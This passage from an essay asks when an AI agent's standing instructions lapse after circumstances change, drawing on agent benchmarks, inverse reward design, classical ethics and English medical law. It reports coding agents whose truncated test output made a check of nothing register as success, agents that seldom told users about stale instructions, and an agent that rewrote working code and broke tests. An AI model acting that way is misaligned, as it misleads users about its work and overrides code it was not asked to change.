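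When the models acted without first reasoning afresh, they often missed this. Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 31 of 75 cases and Qwen3.5-9B in 17. Qwen3-8B made this mistake only 10 times without the note in its prompt, so the note increased its errors. But when the note correctly recorded that a file was locked, it cut Qwen3-8B's forbidden moves from 19 to 3.

Reasoning just before the action helped, but Qwen3-8B still moved the locked file in 21 cases. Qwen3.5-9B often checked the file instead, as it should. All 21 of Qwen3-8B's errors involved a file whose lock had switched before, so the model may have been confusing the new announcement with an earlier one. In a rerun, labelling the announcements in order halved Qwen3-8B's errors from 26 to 13.

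These are small models in an artificial task, but the lesson is easy to apply to the box order. The agent should date its notes and check every Friday whether the order still makes sense, rather than rely on last month's conclusion that it did.

### Changing course

An agent that has noticed a change may still carry on as before. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, studied this with tasks that an agent does by typing commands in a terminal. A successful run often relies on something the task doesn't mention, such as being allowed to write to a certain folder. Their program, AGNI, uses GPT-5.5 to find such an assumption and break it, for example by making the folder read-only. It then checks that the old solution fails and that another one works. The agent gets the same task as before, without being warned of the change.

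After circumstances changed, the average success rate of seven models fell by 30.7 percentage points on the first set of tasks (from 84.1% to 53.4%), by 26.0 points on the second (from 63.6% to 37.6%) and by 16.5 points on the third (from 56.2% to 39.8%). A model's success rate when nothing had changed was a poor guide to how well it adapted. On the first set, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded more often than DeepSeek-V4-Flash when nothing had changed (94.5% against 89.4%) but less often after the change (61.9% against 74.2%).

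On the same set, Singh and colleagues also tried telling the agents what had changed, without telling them what to do about it. If *P* is the success rate in each condition, the share of the loss that this recovers is

(*P*<sub>told</sub> − *P*<sub>not told</sub>) / (*P*<sub>unchanged</sub> − *P*<sub>not told</sub>)

The average was 71.7%, and every model scored between 59.2% and 82.1%. An agent that is told from the start that the folder is read-only doesn't have to notice this for itself, but it can also plan around the restriction and never has to abandon a plan it has already begun. The scores therefore don't establish that most of the difficulty lies in noticing.

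A turn-by-turn analysis of the runs supports this caution. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised the change about equally often, in 80.6% and 80.0% of runs. GPT-5.5 also diagnosed it in 78.5% of runs and revised its strategy in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok-4.20. Of the runs where each model recognised the change, GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in nearly every one and Grok-4.20 in about 59%. The weaker models more often retried what had just failed. A judge based on GPT-5.5 labelled the runs, which might favour GPT-5.5, but scripts checked whether the tasks succeeded, and they showed just as wide a gap (74.5% against 35.5%).

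*STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks whose circumstances change partway through. For example, prices might shift while an agent is looking for the cheapest flight. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 35.39% over 227 tasks. When a change makes a task impossible, the agent passes only if it recognises this and tells the user.

Hui and colleagues compared failed runs with successful ones and describe three errors. Some agents persist with the plan they made before the change, repeatedly calling the same tool with much the same input. Hui and colleagues call this error a dominant one but give no counts. Other agents misread the cause, taking a regulatory restriction for a technical fault. Others adapt but don't check the result, such as an agent that moves resources to where they are needed and stops although there still aren't enough. Models coped fairly well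 with an expired deadline but badly with a failure that set off further failures. Similarly, models had more difficulty with propagated conflicts in STALE.

*Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026), which pairs feasible tasks with blocked ones, reports the same gap between recognising an obstacle and responding to it appropriately. Adjusting the software around the model improved the model's behaviour on tasks it had encountered before, but it is still unclear whether the improvement carries over to new obstacles.

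Practice at giving up a plan seems to help, and an agent gets little of it when everything in its training works as expected. Singh and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on terminal tasks, and afterwards it solved 11.1% of tasks with a broken assumption. It solved 29.5% when half of the training tasks contained a broken assumption, and 37.9% when it also had to label each of its actions, for example as inspecting, diagnosing or revising.

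### Outdated instructions in coding agents

Two studies from autumn 2026 used newer models and examined something closer to standing instructions. Many software projects include a file of instructions that coding agents receive at the start of every session. The code keeps changing, and people forget to update the file.

*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse et al., 2026) examined the effects of three outdated lines from real projects. In 732 runs, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 worked on fixing bugs with each line left as it was, corrected or removed. One line gave a command for running tests in a folder that no longer existed. With that line in place, agents used the old folder in 78 of 80 runs. The command found no tests, but the agents had shortened its output in a way that made the system report success. As a result, in 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the agent's first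 check of its repair tested nothing.

The agents recovered in 130 of the 133 runs where they followed an outdated line, typically within a couple of steps, and they fixed the bugs about as often as they did with a corrected line. But they told the user about the problem in only 21 of these runs, and they never corrected the line or suggested correcting it. Nobody had asked them to maintain the file, and a company might not want agents editing their own instructions, but they could easily have mentioned the problem in the final message. If the purchasing agent dealt with S's new website in this way, the boxes would arrive on time, but the manager would never learn that the instruction was out of date, and the agent might have to find the new site again every Friday.

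Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small projects in which the instruction file required one convention and all the existing code used another. When agents added a feature, 90.1% of their choices followed the file. Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.5, pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs, but 86.2% of its choices in those runs still followed the file. Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol, mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80 runs. In 20 runs, it rewrote working code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17.

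Xu and Wu argue that this happens because the file reaches the model as an instruction, whereas the code arrives as tool output. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that text planted on a web page can't take control of an agent. The same ranking would apply to the purchasing agent, since the manager's order is an instruction and the landlord's email is tool output. Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's settings, telling the agent to follow the existing code where it disagrees with the documentation and to report each inconsistency. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%.

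The agents' original behaviour is easier to defend than these numbers suggest. Xu and Wu count following the file as the error because they designed the file to be the outdated source, but the agents had little way of knowing that. The same mismatch would arise if a team had just adopted a new convention and wanted all new code to use it. Following the written rule and reporting the conflict, as Claude Code did, would then be right, and the added sentence would lead the agent to ignore the new rule. (Codex CLI's rewriting of code that worked is hard to defend either way.)

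### Changes that remove the purpose

In nearly all of these experiments, the goal is still worth pursuing after the change. Chao and colleagues test whether a model keeps up with facts about a user. Singh and colleagues keep the goal fixed and break one of the means to it, and the outdated lines that Mehtiyev and colleagues studied were also about means. In the terms used for the box order, a feasibility condition fails in both of these studies. Some tasks in PM-Bench do stop being worth doing, but only because somebody cancels them.

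Agents that notice changes in feasibility conditions may not notice changes in purpose conditions, because a broken means tends to obstruct the agent's work. In AGNI's tasks, the agents ran into the changed part of the system in more than 90% of runs on every set, and most of them then recognised that something was different. The warehouse closure does not obstruct the purchasing agent's work in this way.

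Two searches of preprints from 2026 found no experiment on whether an agent notices that a standing instruction has lost its purpose when it is still easy to carry out, as with the instruction to fill the closing warehouse. One may exist under another description, but nobody seems to have measured how often an agent would keep following such an instruction.

Such a test wouldn't be hard to build. An agent could place the Friday order for several simulated months, with the landlord's email among thousands of others. In a matching version, a second email would explain that the company wants the boxes for the move, so that an agent couldn't score well by stopping at every mention of a closure. The experimenters could record separately whether the agent opened the landlord's email, connected the lease with the order, and held the order. They would also have to decide the right response when there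 is no second email, which depends on what the manager would have wanted if they had known about the lease.

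## Asking whether the instruction would still be given

An agent can apply the counterfactual-issuance test to any background condition. The condition is an implicit precondition of an instruction if, other things equal, the principal would have given the instruction with the condition true but not with it false.

This question is about an imagined principal who knows whether the condition holds. The real manager might have ordered boxes for a closing warehouse because they hadn't been told about the closure.

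The test gives sensible answers in the easy cases. If the manager had known about the roadworks at the north gate, they would still have given the same order, so an open north gate isn't an implicit precondition. But they wouldn't have ordered weekly deliveries to an empty building, so a working warehouse is an implicit precondition.

The phrase "other things equal" needs some care, because closing a warehouse changes other things too. If the agent imagines that a warehouse has closed, it should also imagine that the warehouse no longer ships hundreds of boxes a week. It should include the consequences of the change and hold everything else fixed.

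The test also works badly for authority conditions if "the principal" means the person who gave the order. A manager who knew in January that they would leave in June would still have given the instruction, but their authority ended when they left. The agent has to ask whether the person now in charge of purchasing would give it.

### Equity and promises

The idea goes back at least to Aristotle's chapter *Of equity* in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Laws use general terms, but on some matters no general statement is correct, so the lawgiver writes what holds in most cases, knowing it won't hold in all. When an exception comes up, Aristotle thinks it right to correct the law as the lawgiver would if present, and as they would have written it had they thought of the case. He blames neither the law nor the lawgiver, because the difficulty comes from the variety of human affairs. Such a correction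 is like the lead ruler that some Greek builders bent to fit each stone.

Aristotle's exceptions can exist from the day the law passes, but a standing instruction may be right every Friday for months and then go wrong because something changes. In *On Benefits*, the Roman philosopher Seneca considers how such changes affect promises. He might promise to plead a case in court and then learn that its purpose is to set a precedent for an attack on his father, or promise to travel and then hear that there are robbers on the road. He holds that a promise binds him only if conditions are the same as when he made it.

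Taken literally, this would release him from every promise, since something has always changed. In his examples, only larger changes release him. He will go out to supper in cold weather because he promised to, but not if it is snowing. He will attend a betrothal feast with indigestion, but not with a fever. The counterfactual-issuance test explains the difference fairly well, because people accept supper invitations knowing that the evening may be cold.

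In *Lying*, part of his *Summa Theologiae*, Thomas Aquinas cites Seneca to argue that people who break a promise may be neither lying nor unfaithful. They didn't lie if they meant what they said and took the usual conditions for granted, and they aren't being unfaithful if those conditions no longer hold. Aquinas's example is the apostle Paul, who had promised to return to Corinth but met with obstacles.

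In *Epieikeia*, the part of the same work about equity, Aquinas considers a law that people must return anything left with them for safekeeping. He says it would be wrong to return a sword to its owner while the owner was in a mad fury. He also adds a limit that Aristotle's chapter lacks, which is that people may depart from the letter of the law on their own in obvious cases like this one but need a decision from the ruler when the case is doubtful.

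The purchasing agent is in a harder position than Seneca. Someone who has made a promise can ask themselves what they assumed, but the agent has to work out what someone else assumed.

### Three versions of the question

The question "Would the manager have given this instruction?" can mean at least three things. Suppose the manager gave it in January and today is a Friday in late June.

- **Then**: If the manager had known in January what is true now, would they have given the same instruction?
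- **Exception**: If this case had occurred to the manager in January, would they have written in an exception for it?
- **Now**: Knowing today's facts and having today's wishes, would the manager give the instruction today?

The answers differ in three cases:

| What has changed | Then | Exception | Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warehouse is about to close | Yes | Stop ordering two weeks before the closure | No |
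| There is a 25% import duty | Not in the same words | Count the duty towards the £4,000 | Only with the duty counted |
| The manager prefers a smaller stock | Yes | None | No, they would ask for 300 boxes |

In the closure case, suppose the company doesn't need boxes for the move. A manager who had known in January that the warehouse would close at the end of June would still have given the instruction, because the warehouse needed boxes for nearly six months. An agent that asks only the "then" question will therefore spend £2,560 on boxes for a building that closes in a week. That question concerns the instruction as a whole, but only the last few orders are pointless. The other two questions avoid this mistake.

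The duty raises the cost of a box from £8 to £10. Suppose the manager meant £4,000 as the most the company should pay for boxes in a week. They would then have worded the instruction differently in January, but the agent can't work out what to do from this alone. It can by answering the "exception" question, because the answer provides an amendment. With the duty counted, the agent can buy at most 400 boxes instead of 500, and the usual order of 320 is still within the limit.

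In the last case, the warehouse, prices and sales are the same as in January. The manager now worries more about tying up money in stock, and would rather keep 300 boxes than 500. In January they wanted 500 in exactly these circumstances, so they wouldn't have written an exception. If they gave the instruction today, the agent would buy 120 boxes for £960.

A change of mind like this wouldn't release someone from a promise. Seneca calls it mere fickleness to back out when nothing else has changed. But the manager doesn't owe the agent anything and may change the order for any reason, so the agent should normally go by what the manager wants now.

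It doesn't follow that the agent should act on every suspicion that the manager has changed their mind. The manager may not have heard about the duty, but they know their own wishes and could have told the agent if those had changed. So their silence is better evidence that their wishes haven't changed than that the facts haven't, at least if they remember giving the instruction.

People sometimes give instructions to overrule their own later wishes, as when a saver asks a bank to lock money away until December. Doctors and relatives often face a more serious version of the problem when they have to decide for patients who can no longer decide for themselves. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides the usual standard for such decisions into the "counterfactual question" of what the patient would have chosen in the present circumstances if they were able to, and the moral claim that this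 is the right choice to make. The division is also useful for instructions, because an agent may correctly predict what the manager would say and still have no authority to act on the prediction.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their treatment preferences in ways that were hard to predict. It distinguishes predicting what a patient thinks now about a future illness from predicting what that patient will think later.

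### Instructions as evidence

An agent is rarely certain what the manager would have done, so a version of the test that uses probabilities is helpful. The agent can treat the instruction as evidence of what the principal wants, given the circumstances the principal had in mind. This approach comes from *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017).

In their example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward function, a formula that scores a robot's behaviour. She wants the robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She doesn't expect lava, so her formula doesn't penalise it, and a robot that simply maximises its score may drive straight through it.

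Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the formula as an observation about what Alice wants, not as the definition of it. They assume that she tends to write formulas that lead to good behaviour in the environment she has in mind:

P(*w̃* | *w*\*, *M̃*) ∝ exp(β E[*w*\*ᵀφ(ξ)])

Here *w*\* is the set of weights Alice really places on things such as grass and speed, *w̃* is the set she writes down, and *M̃* is the environment she designs for. ξ is a route that a robot following *w̃* might take through *M̃*, and φ(ξ) counts the route's features, such as squares of grass. The expectation E is therefore how well the robot would do in *M̃* by Alice's real standards. β measures how reliably she picks good formulas. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that her real weights are *w*:

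P(*w*\* = *w* | *w̃*, *M̃*) ∝ [exp(β*w*ᵀφ̃) / Z̃(*w*)] P(*w*)

φ̃ is the average of φ(ξ) over those routes, and P(*w*) is the probability of *w* before anyone reads the formula. Z̃(*w*) adds up the exponential term for every formula Alice could have written.

Since *M̃* contains no lava, the robot would behave the same way there whatever weight it gave to lava. Alice's formula is therefore no evidence about the right weight for lava, and the robot should remain as uncertain about it as before.

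The same reasoning applies to the box order. Let *i* be the instruction, *c* the circumstances the manager had in mind, and θ what the manager wants:

P(θ | *i*, *c*) ∝ P(*i* | θ, *c*) P(θ)

Suppose the agent starts with a 5% probability that the manager wants 500 boxes whatever happens, and a 95% probability that they want them only while the warehouse is in use. The manager could have given the actual instruction or a version that adds "until the warehouse closes". An instruction scores 1 if it does what the manager wants and 0 if it doesn't, and β is 3. The agent can then run the test in three steps:

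1. In January, nobody expected a closure, so both wordings would have led to the same orders. The manager was equally likely to use either, whatever they wanted. The instruction is no evidence on this point, and the probabilities stay at 5% and 95%.
2. The agent imagines the manager choosing between the two wordings with the closure in view. A manager who wanted boxes whatever happened would choose the actual wording with probability e³/(e³ + 1), or 95.3%. One who wanted them only while the warehouse was in use would choose it with probability 4.7%.
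3. Averaging these gives 0.05 × 0.953 + 0.95 × 0.047, or about 9%. This is the probability that the manager would give the same instruction in the present circumstances.

If the manager had given the instruction after the company announced the closure, the probability that they wanted boxes whatever happened would be 51% instead of 5%. So the agent needs to know what the manager knew when giving the instruction, and few instructions come with a record of that. The calculation also assumes that the manager's wishes haven't changed since January.

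Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method on simulated maps. Alice designed her formula for a map that was 70% dirt and 30% grass, but the test map was 5% lava. Robots that took the formula literally entered the lava more often than robots that inferred a range of things Alice might want and planned for the worst of them. The method helped even when the robot had only 50 numerical readings for each square and no label for lava. But all the robots did worse when Alice's formula relied on a classifier that could mistake lava for something else.

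Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that when the robot plans for the worst, it avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, even a giant pot of gold. An equally cautious purchasing agent might stop ordering because of the roadworks. The researchers expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be important.

What counts as cautious also depends on the point of comparison. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared outcomes with the robot's starting position, the robot tended to stay where it was if it was very uncertain. When they compared them with its usual behaviour in the original environment, it tried to carry on much as before. The second approach worked best in a preliminary trial, which they thought was because the new maps resembled the old ones. For the purchasing agent, the two options would be placing no order and placing the usual one, and the formula doesn't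 determine which is safer.

Later research varied the assumptions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the designer may be unable to write a formula for exactly what they want. Likewise, a manager's wishes may be too subtle to put in one sentence. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate formula for each of several environments, and the robot infers a single set of wishes from all of them. A manager could similarly say what to order in a normal week, a holiday week and the last week before a closure.

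*Masked IRL* (2025) combines instructions with demonstrations. The instruction "Stay away" is ambiguous, and so is a single example of a robot arm's path, but together they may show that the person wants the robot to stay away from a laptop. The purchasing agent could likewise look at the orders the manager used to place in person.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) instead assumes that, given what the designer wants, the written formula doesn't depend on the environment. This assumption fits the box order less well. The manager wrote the instruction after looking at the shelves, so the number 500 reflects both what the manager wants and how busy the warehouse was in January.

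### Small changes and simple rules

Testing one condition at a time can miss changes that matter only together. Suppose S raises its price by 10%, its deliveries start taking a week longer, and the company's sales fall by a fifth. The manager might have given the same order despite any one of these changes, but not despite all three. In that case the instruction is stale, even though none of the three conditions is an implicit precondition by itself.

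The agent can deal with this by applying the test to all the changes it knows about at once. With 20 background conditions, more than a million combinations could fail, but the agent only has to test the one that has occurred. This also covers changes that cancel each other out, such as a closure and a need for boxes for the move. But the agent then has to keep track of small changes it would otherwise ignore.

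The agent should also compare today with the day the manager gave the instruction, or last confirmed it. If S raises its price by 1% a week, a box that cost £8 will cost £13.42 after a year, but an agent that compares each Friday with the previous one will never find a change worth mentioning.

A principal may also know that a simple rule will sometimes give bad results and choose it anyway, as Aristotle's lawgiver does. Suppose the manager knows that sales drop every August and that some boxes ordered then will sit unused for months. They may still prefer a little waste to having the agent forecast sales. An agent that asked only whether the manager needed this week's boxes would skip the August orders and undo that decision.

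Asking whether the manager would have written an exception works better here. The manager wouldn't have written one for August, but would have written one for the closure, because that exception saves £2,560 a week and is easy to apply. For this to work, the agent has to imagine that the case had occurred to the manager, but still count the drawbacks of having the exception, including the mistakes the agent would make in applying it and the trouble it would cause people who rely on regular deliveries.

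Seneca also thought that some commitments were worth keeping after their basis had gone. Zeno, the founder of Seneca's school, promised to lend a man 500 denarii and then learned that the man was of doubtful character. Zeno lent the money anyway to keep his word. Seneca approved because the sum was small, and said that not even Zeno would have done it for a larger one.

### Predicting a particular person

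All versions of the test depend on the agent's ability to predict the principal. Several recent studies measured how well language models predict individual people, but none covered outdated standing instructions.

The most encouraging results come from Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They asked people which personal data an AI assistant could share in various situations, then had a system based on OpenAI's o3-mini predict the same people's other answers. It was right 85.1% of the time overall, and 94.4% of the time on the quarter of decisions where it was most confident.

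These figures are less impressive than they look, because a system that always guessed that the person would allow sharing would have scored 69%. The model scored 66.9% without any of the person's earlier decisions, and 77.7% with decisions from one to four earlier requests. Wu and colleagues also left out answers other than "always" and "never", which probably made the task easier. For one person whose choices varied widely between subjects, the system was right only 49% of the time.

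In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) found much smaller gains from personal information. They gave GPT-4.1 a person's answers to more than 500 questions and asked it to respond as that person in 19 new studies. They scored accuracy from 0 to 1 by how close the model's answers were to the person's. The model scored 0.748 with all the personal information, 0.746 with only demographic facts such as age and income, and 0.734 with no personal information. On a seven-point scale, having all the personal information reduced the average error from about 1.6 points to 1.5.

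The personal information did help the model rank people. The correlation between its answers and theirs averaged 0.20, compared with 0.08 without that information. Peng and colleagues also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but no set-up exceeded a correlation of 0.232.

The same study bears on the worry that an agent will attribute its own preferences to the manager. When the model answered on someone's behalf, its answers differed from that person's real answers by an average of 0.252 on a scale from 0 to 1, but from the answers it gave with no personal information by only 0.175. Guessing close to the average is reasonable when little is known about a person, but the model's average was often wrong. For example, its answers were more accepting of hiring by algorithm than those of the people it was imitating, and they tended to reflect facts that those people didn't know.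 A purchasing agent with similar tendencies might wrongly infer that the manager chose S for its price.

Two other papers are discouraging. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had models read particular people's social media posts and then complete a personality questionnaire as those people. The posts didn't consistently improve the answers, and longer extracts didn't reliably reduce the errors. The models included GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, which are now old. In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), a model's answers on a benchmark became less like people's after the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Asking an ordinary chat model to play a particular person didn't improve its predictions about individuals.

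An agent would still make some of the errors even if it knew exactly what the principal had said before. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people what an assistant should be allowed to do, then had them supervise a simulated one. Among those who approved or refused every action themselves, the outcomes matched their earlier preferences only about 75% of the time, although whole sessions averaged about 11 minutes. Seeing an action in context may have changed their minds, or the first question may not have captured what they wanted.

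People aren't reliable at this either. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* reports that relatives and others who decide for patients often wrongly predict what those patients want. Some researchers have therefore proposed training a language model on a patient's messages and other writing to predict which treatments the patient would want. Marchegiani (2026) objects in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that if the writing contains evidence of the patient's wishes, doctors can read it directly, and if it doesn't, the model will produce a plausible answer based at best on what other people want.

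Marchegiani's objection also suggests how the purchasing agent should use the test. If the agent has an email explaining the manager's choice of S, it should rely on that email and quote it when reporting its decision. Without one, it is guessing what managers in general would want. That guess is good enough for the closure, because hardly any manager would pay to fill a building the company was about to leave, but not for the choice between S and T, where sensible managers could disagree.

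## How courts decide whether changed circumstances end an instruction

Courts sometimes have to decide whether an instruction still holds when nobody can ask the person who gave it. In England and Wales, this happens when an adult refuses a medical treatment in advance (an "advance decision") and then loses the mental capacity to decide. If the advance decision is valid and applies to the treatment, it has the same legal effect as if the patient were refusing now, and doctors must follow it even if they think the treatment would be in the patient's best interests.

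If the refusal is invalid or doesn't apply, doctors or a judge must decide whether treatment is in the patient's best interests, and the refusal still counts as evidence of what the patient wanted. The box order worked similarly in default logic, where news of the closure removed the agent's reason to order but didn't forbid it from ordering.

### Validity and applicability

Under section 25 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a refusal is invalid if the patient has done any of these things:

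- withdrawn it while they still had capacity
- later given someone else power over the same decision, in a document called a lasting power of attorney
- done anything else "clearly inconsistent" with the refusal remaining their fixed decision

Even a valid refusal doesn't apply if the patient can still decide, or if the treatment or circumstances differ from those it specifies. Under subsection (4)(c), it also doesn't apply if there are reasonable grounds to believe that circumstances exist which the patient didn't anticipate and which would have affected the decision.

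Roughly, a refusal of treatment can become invalid when the patient changes. The government's *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* give the example of a Jehovah's Witness who has refused blood transfusions and may make her refusal invalid by converting to Islam and marrying a Muslim man. Subsection (4)(c) roughly covers changes in the world around the patient. In the *Notes*' example, a refusal may cease to apply if new medicines make treating a condition much less of a burden.

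Read literally, subsection (4)(c) is easier to satisfy than the counterfactual-issuance test. It requires only reasonable grounds to believe that the new circumstances would have "affected" the decision. A patient's decision could count as affected even if they would still have refused, but in different words. The import duty on boxes would pass such a test because the manager would still have wanted the boxes but would have worded the spending limit differently.

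### Mrs W's blood transfusion

In September 2021, an 80-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease, known in court as Mrs W, was in hospital with an ulcerated stomach tumour that had bled. Her haemoglobin had fallen to 5.0 grams per decilitre (at least 12 is normal), and her surgeon thought another bleed could kill her at any moment. She was a Jehovah's Witness, and in 2001 she had signed a document refusing blood "under any and all circumstances". Mr Justice Poole heard the case by telephone overnight and gave his reasons in *Re PW* (2021).

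Everyone agreed that the refusal applied to the transfusion, but they disputed whether it was valid, and there was evidence on both sides. Mrs W had never withdrawn the refusal, and she had attended Witness meetings until very recently. But in 2020 she had given her four children, who were hostile to the Witnesses, power over her medical care except for life-sustaining treatment, and had told them nothing about refusing blood. In 2021 she had asked staff to remove a mistaken "do not resuscitate" notice from her records, again apparently without mentioning blood.

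On the day of the application, a geriatrician asked the patient whether she would accept a transfusion if it would save her life. She said yes, if the blood was clean. Half an hour later she refused, and when he told her she would die, she replied, "In that case, I'll die." He first recorded that she had the capacity to refuse, but after reflection he told the court that she didn't. He thought she had been reasoning in the first conversation and reciting stock phrases in the second.

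The judge ruled that the refusal was no longer valid and that a transfusion was in her best interests. He held that a patient's words count as well as actions, even after the patient has lost capacity. He reasoned that even if her two answers deserved equal weight, a refusal she kept to only some of the time was hardly "fixed".

Silence is good evidence of a change of mind only if the person would otherwise have spoken, and, as the judge acknowledged, Mrs W may have kept the refusal from her children because they disliked her religion. His reading of "fixed" also means that a confused patient who alternates between accepting and refusing may lose the protection of the refusal. But it would be hard to defend letting a patient die because of a twenty-year-old form when she had just said she would accept blood.

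### AB's living will

A 2025 case involved subsection (4)(c). AB, a 43-year-old man, suffered severe brain damage after a cardiac arrest in May 2024. A month earlier, he had apparently signed a "living will" that refused tube feeding and other life-prolonging treatment if he had brain damage and was unlikely to recover enough to live without full-time care. Nobody gave the document to his doctors for nearly four months. Even then they kept tube feeding him, partly because hospital staff had wrongly recorded that he had emerged from a prolonged disorder of consciousness.

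Mr Justice Poole was again the judge in *Re AB (ADRT: Validity and Applicability)* (2025). AB wasn't a lawyer, so the judge interpreted the unclear parts of his document by reading it as a whole. The last condition AB listed was that he was unlikely to regain the ability to make these decisions himself. This could have been another situation in which he refused treatment, or a requirement that had to be met in every situation listed. The judge chose the second reading, partly because AB had stressed how much he valued making his own choices, and so would have wanted to decide for himself if he could.

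An expert in neurological rehabilitation then testified that AB had never emerged from the disorder and would always need full-time care, so the circumstances AB had specified were present.

None of the parties relied on subsection (4)(c), but the judge considered it anyway. AB might not have anticipated being kept alive for a year before anyone ruled on his refusal. But that would matter only if it would have affected his decision, and the judge was certain that the delay would only have reinforced it.

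An agent could reason in the same two steps, asking first whether the principal had anticipated the change and then how it would have affected the instruction. If the company's sales unexpectedly doubled, the manager would want the boxes even more, so the change would not be a reason to stop ordering them.

If the document was genuine, it was unusually good evidence of AB's wishes. He had signed it only a month before his injury, and it gave his reasons, including his grandmother's dementia and what he had learned about brain damage after a relative's death. His family alleged that the document was forged or that he had signed it under pressure, but they dropped both claims by the first day of a planned four-day hearing. *Re AB (Disclosure of Position Statements)* (2025) records the resulting agreement that tube feeding would stop once AB had moved to a hospice.

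He died on 8 July 2025. Celia Kitzinger (2025) objects in *Authenticity of a "Living Will"* that the dispute led to many months of treatment he had lawfully refused. She co-directs a project that observes hearings in the Court of Protection, which decided both cases.

### Who can undo a refusal

Subsection (4)(c) protects patients from refusals they would not have wanted to apply, but it also gives other people a way to override refusals they disagree with. In *Advance Decisions*, the barrister Alex Ruck Keene (2026) describes how someone could argue that a patient with dementia who now seems willing to be treated hadn't anticipated feeling this way, and wouldn't have refused if they had. Ruck Keene thinks this argument comes "perilously close to replacing P's autonomy with paternalism", where P is the patient. It could also be made in a great many cases, because few people can foresee in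 detail what living with an illness will be like.

Philosophers have argued about a similar case, which Heywood (2014) summarises in *Revisiting Advance Decision Making Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005*. Margo has dementia and is happy, painting the same pictures and eating banana and jam sandwiches. Before her illness, she refused life-saving treatment if she ever developed dementia, and now she needs antibiotics. Ronald Dworkin argued that doctors should respect the refusal because it expresses the kind of life she wanted to lead. Rebecca Dresser replied that people revise their goals as their lives change, and that an advance refusal leaves the patient out of the discussion when it matters most.

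Heywood is concerned about the burden of proof. In *HE v A Hospital NHS Trust* (2003), a woman had refused blood as a Jehovah's Witness and later became engaged to a Muslim. Mr Justice Munby held that those relying on a refusal must prove that it is still valid and applicable, and that any doubt should be resolved in favour of preserving life. He authorised the transfusion. Heywood accepts that the refusal may have lost its basis along with her faith, but points out that it was detailed, witnessed and only two years old. An opponent of the refusal seemingly needed only to raise some doubt. In Mrs W's case, the judge placed the burden on the hospital, which is fairer to the patient, though the hospital still won.

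A ruling from November 2025 shows how several objections can combine. According to Kitzinger (2025), who observed the hearings, a woman of 88 had signed a document refusing any treatment that required going into hospital. Two years later, she had dementia and was living in a nursing home. Her daughter said the woman had signed the document to get a visiting nurse to leave, and had refused to have it read back to her. The woman had since let her daughter persuade her to go into hospital, and now said the decision would be up to the nurses.

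The judge ruled that the refusal was invalid because the patient had repeatedly acted against it. Her own lawyer had also argued, as a fallback, that it didn't apply, because in 2023 she had believed she had terminal cancer and hadn't anticipated being well enough to chat and sing with the staff. On these facts the ruling seems reasonable, and Kitzinger accepts that the judge was entitled to make it. But people often become more compliant as they grow frail, and if going along with a doctor counts against a refusal, the refusal will tend to fail when the patient most depends on it.

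Some people try to prevent this by adding that their refusal should stand even if they later seem content. This should help under subsection (4)(c), because it shows they anticipated being content. It helps less against a claim that the decision is invalid, because Ruck Keene concludes that an advance decision can't bind others to ignore later behaviour that contradicts it. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *When is an advance decision to refuse treatment not binding?* compares such a refusal to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast. The article acknowledges the case for holding patients to their word, but expresses doubt that doctors or courts would stand by while a patient tried to undo a refusal.

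Auckland (2018), in *Protecting me from my directive*, worries more about following refusals that patients didn't fully understand or that no longer reflect their values. She wants patients to discuss a refusal with a health professional before making it, and suggests they record the values behind it and any circumstances that would cancel it. This would also help people who fear that others will override their refusals, because a judge would have to guess less.

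But formalities can also cause trouble. Ruck Keene describes a man with motor neurone disease, XB, who could communicate only by moving his eyes. His refusal was on a form from the internet with a box marked "valid until", and a professional had entered a date without discussing it with him. The case reached court only days before that date, by which time he seemed unable to make a new refusal. The judge found that he had never intended a time limit, so the refusal stood.

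### When an agent's authority ends

The law of agency is closer to the purchasing agent's situation, because it covers people who act for others in business. Under section 3.09 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), an influential summary of United States law, an agent's authority ends when the agent and principal have agreed that it will. It also ends when circumstances arise from which the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal "no longer would assent" to the agent's acting for them. For example, an agent told to sell land at a fixed price should not simply sell at that price after learning that drillers have struck oil next door.

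This is close to the "now" version of the counterfactual-issuance test, except that it depends on what the agent should conclude. If the purchasing agent has read the landlord's email and has no reason to think the company needs boxes for the move, its authority to order has probably ended. If it had no way of knowing about the lease, its authority continues, even though the company has no more use for the boxes than in the first case.

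Supplier S is in a different position, because it can't see what the agent knows. Under the Restatement, an agent's apparent authority, which is the authority outsiders reasonably believe it has, doesn't end just because its actual authority does. The company may therefore have to pay for an order the agent should not have placed.

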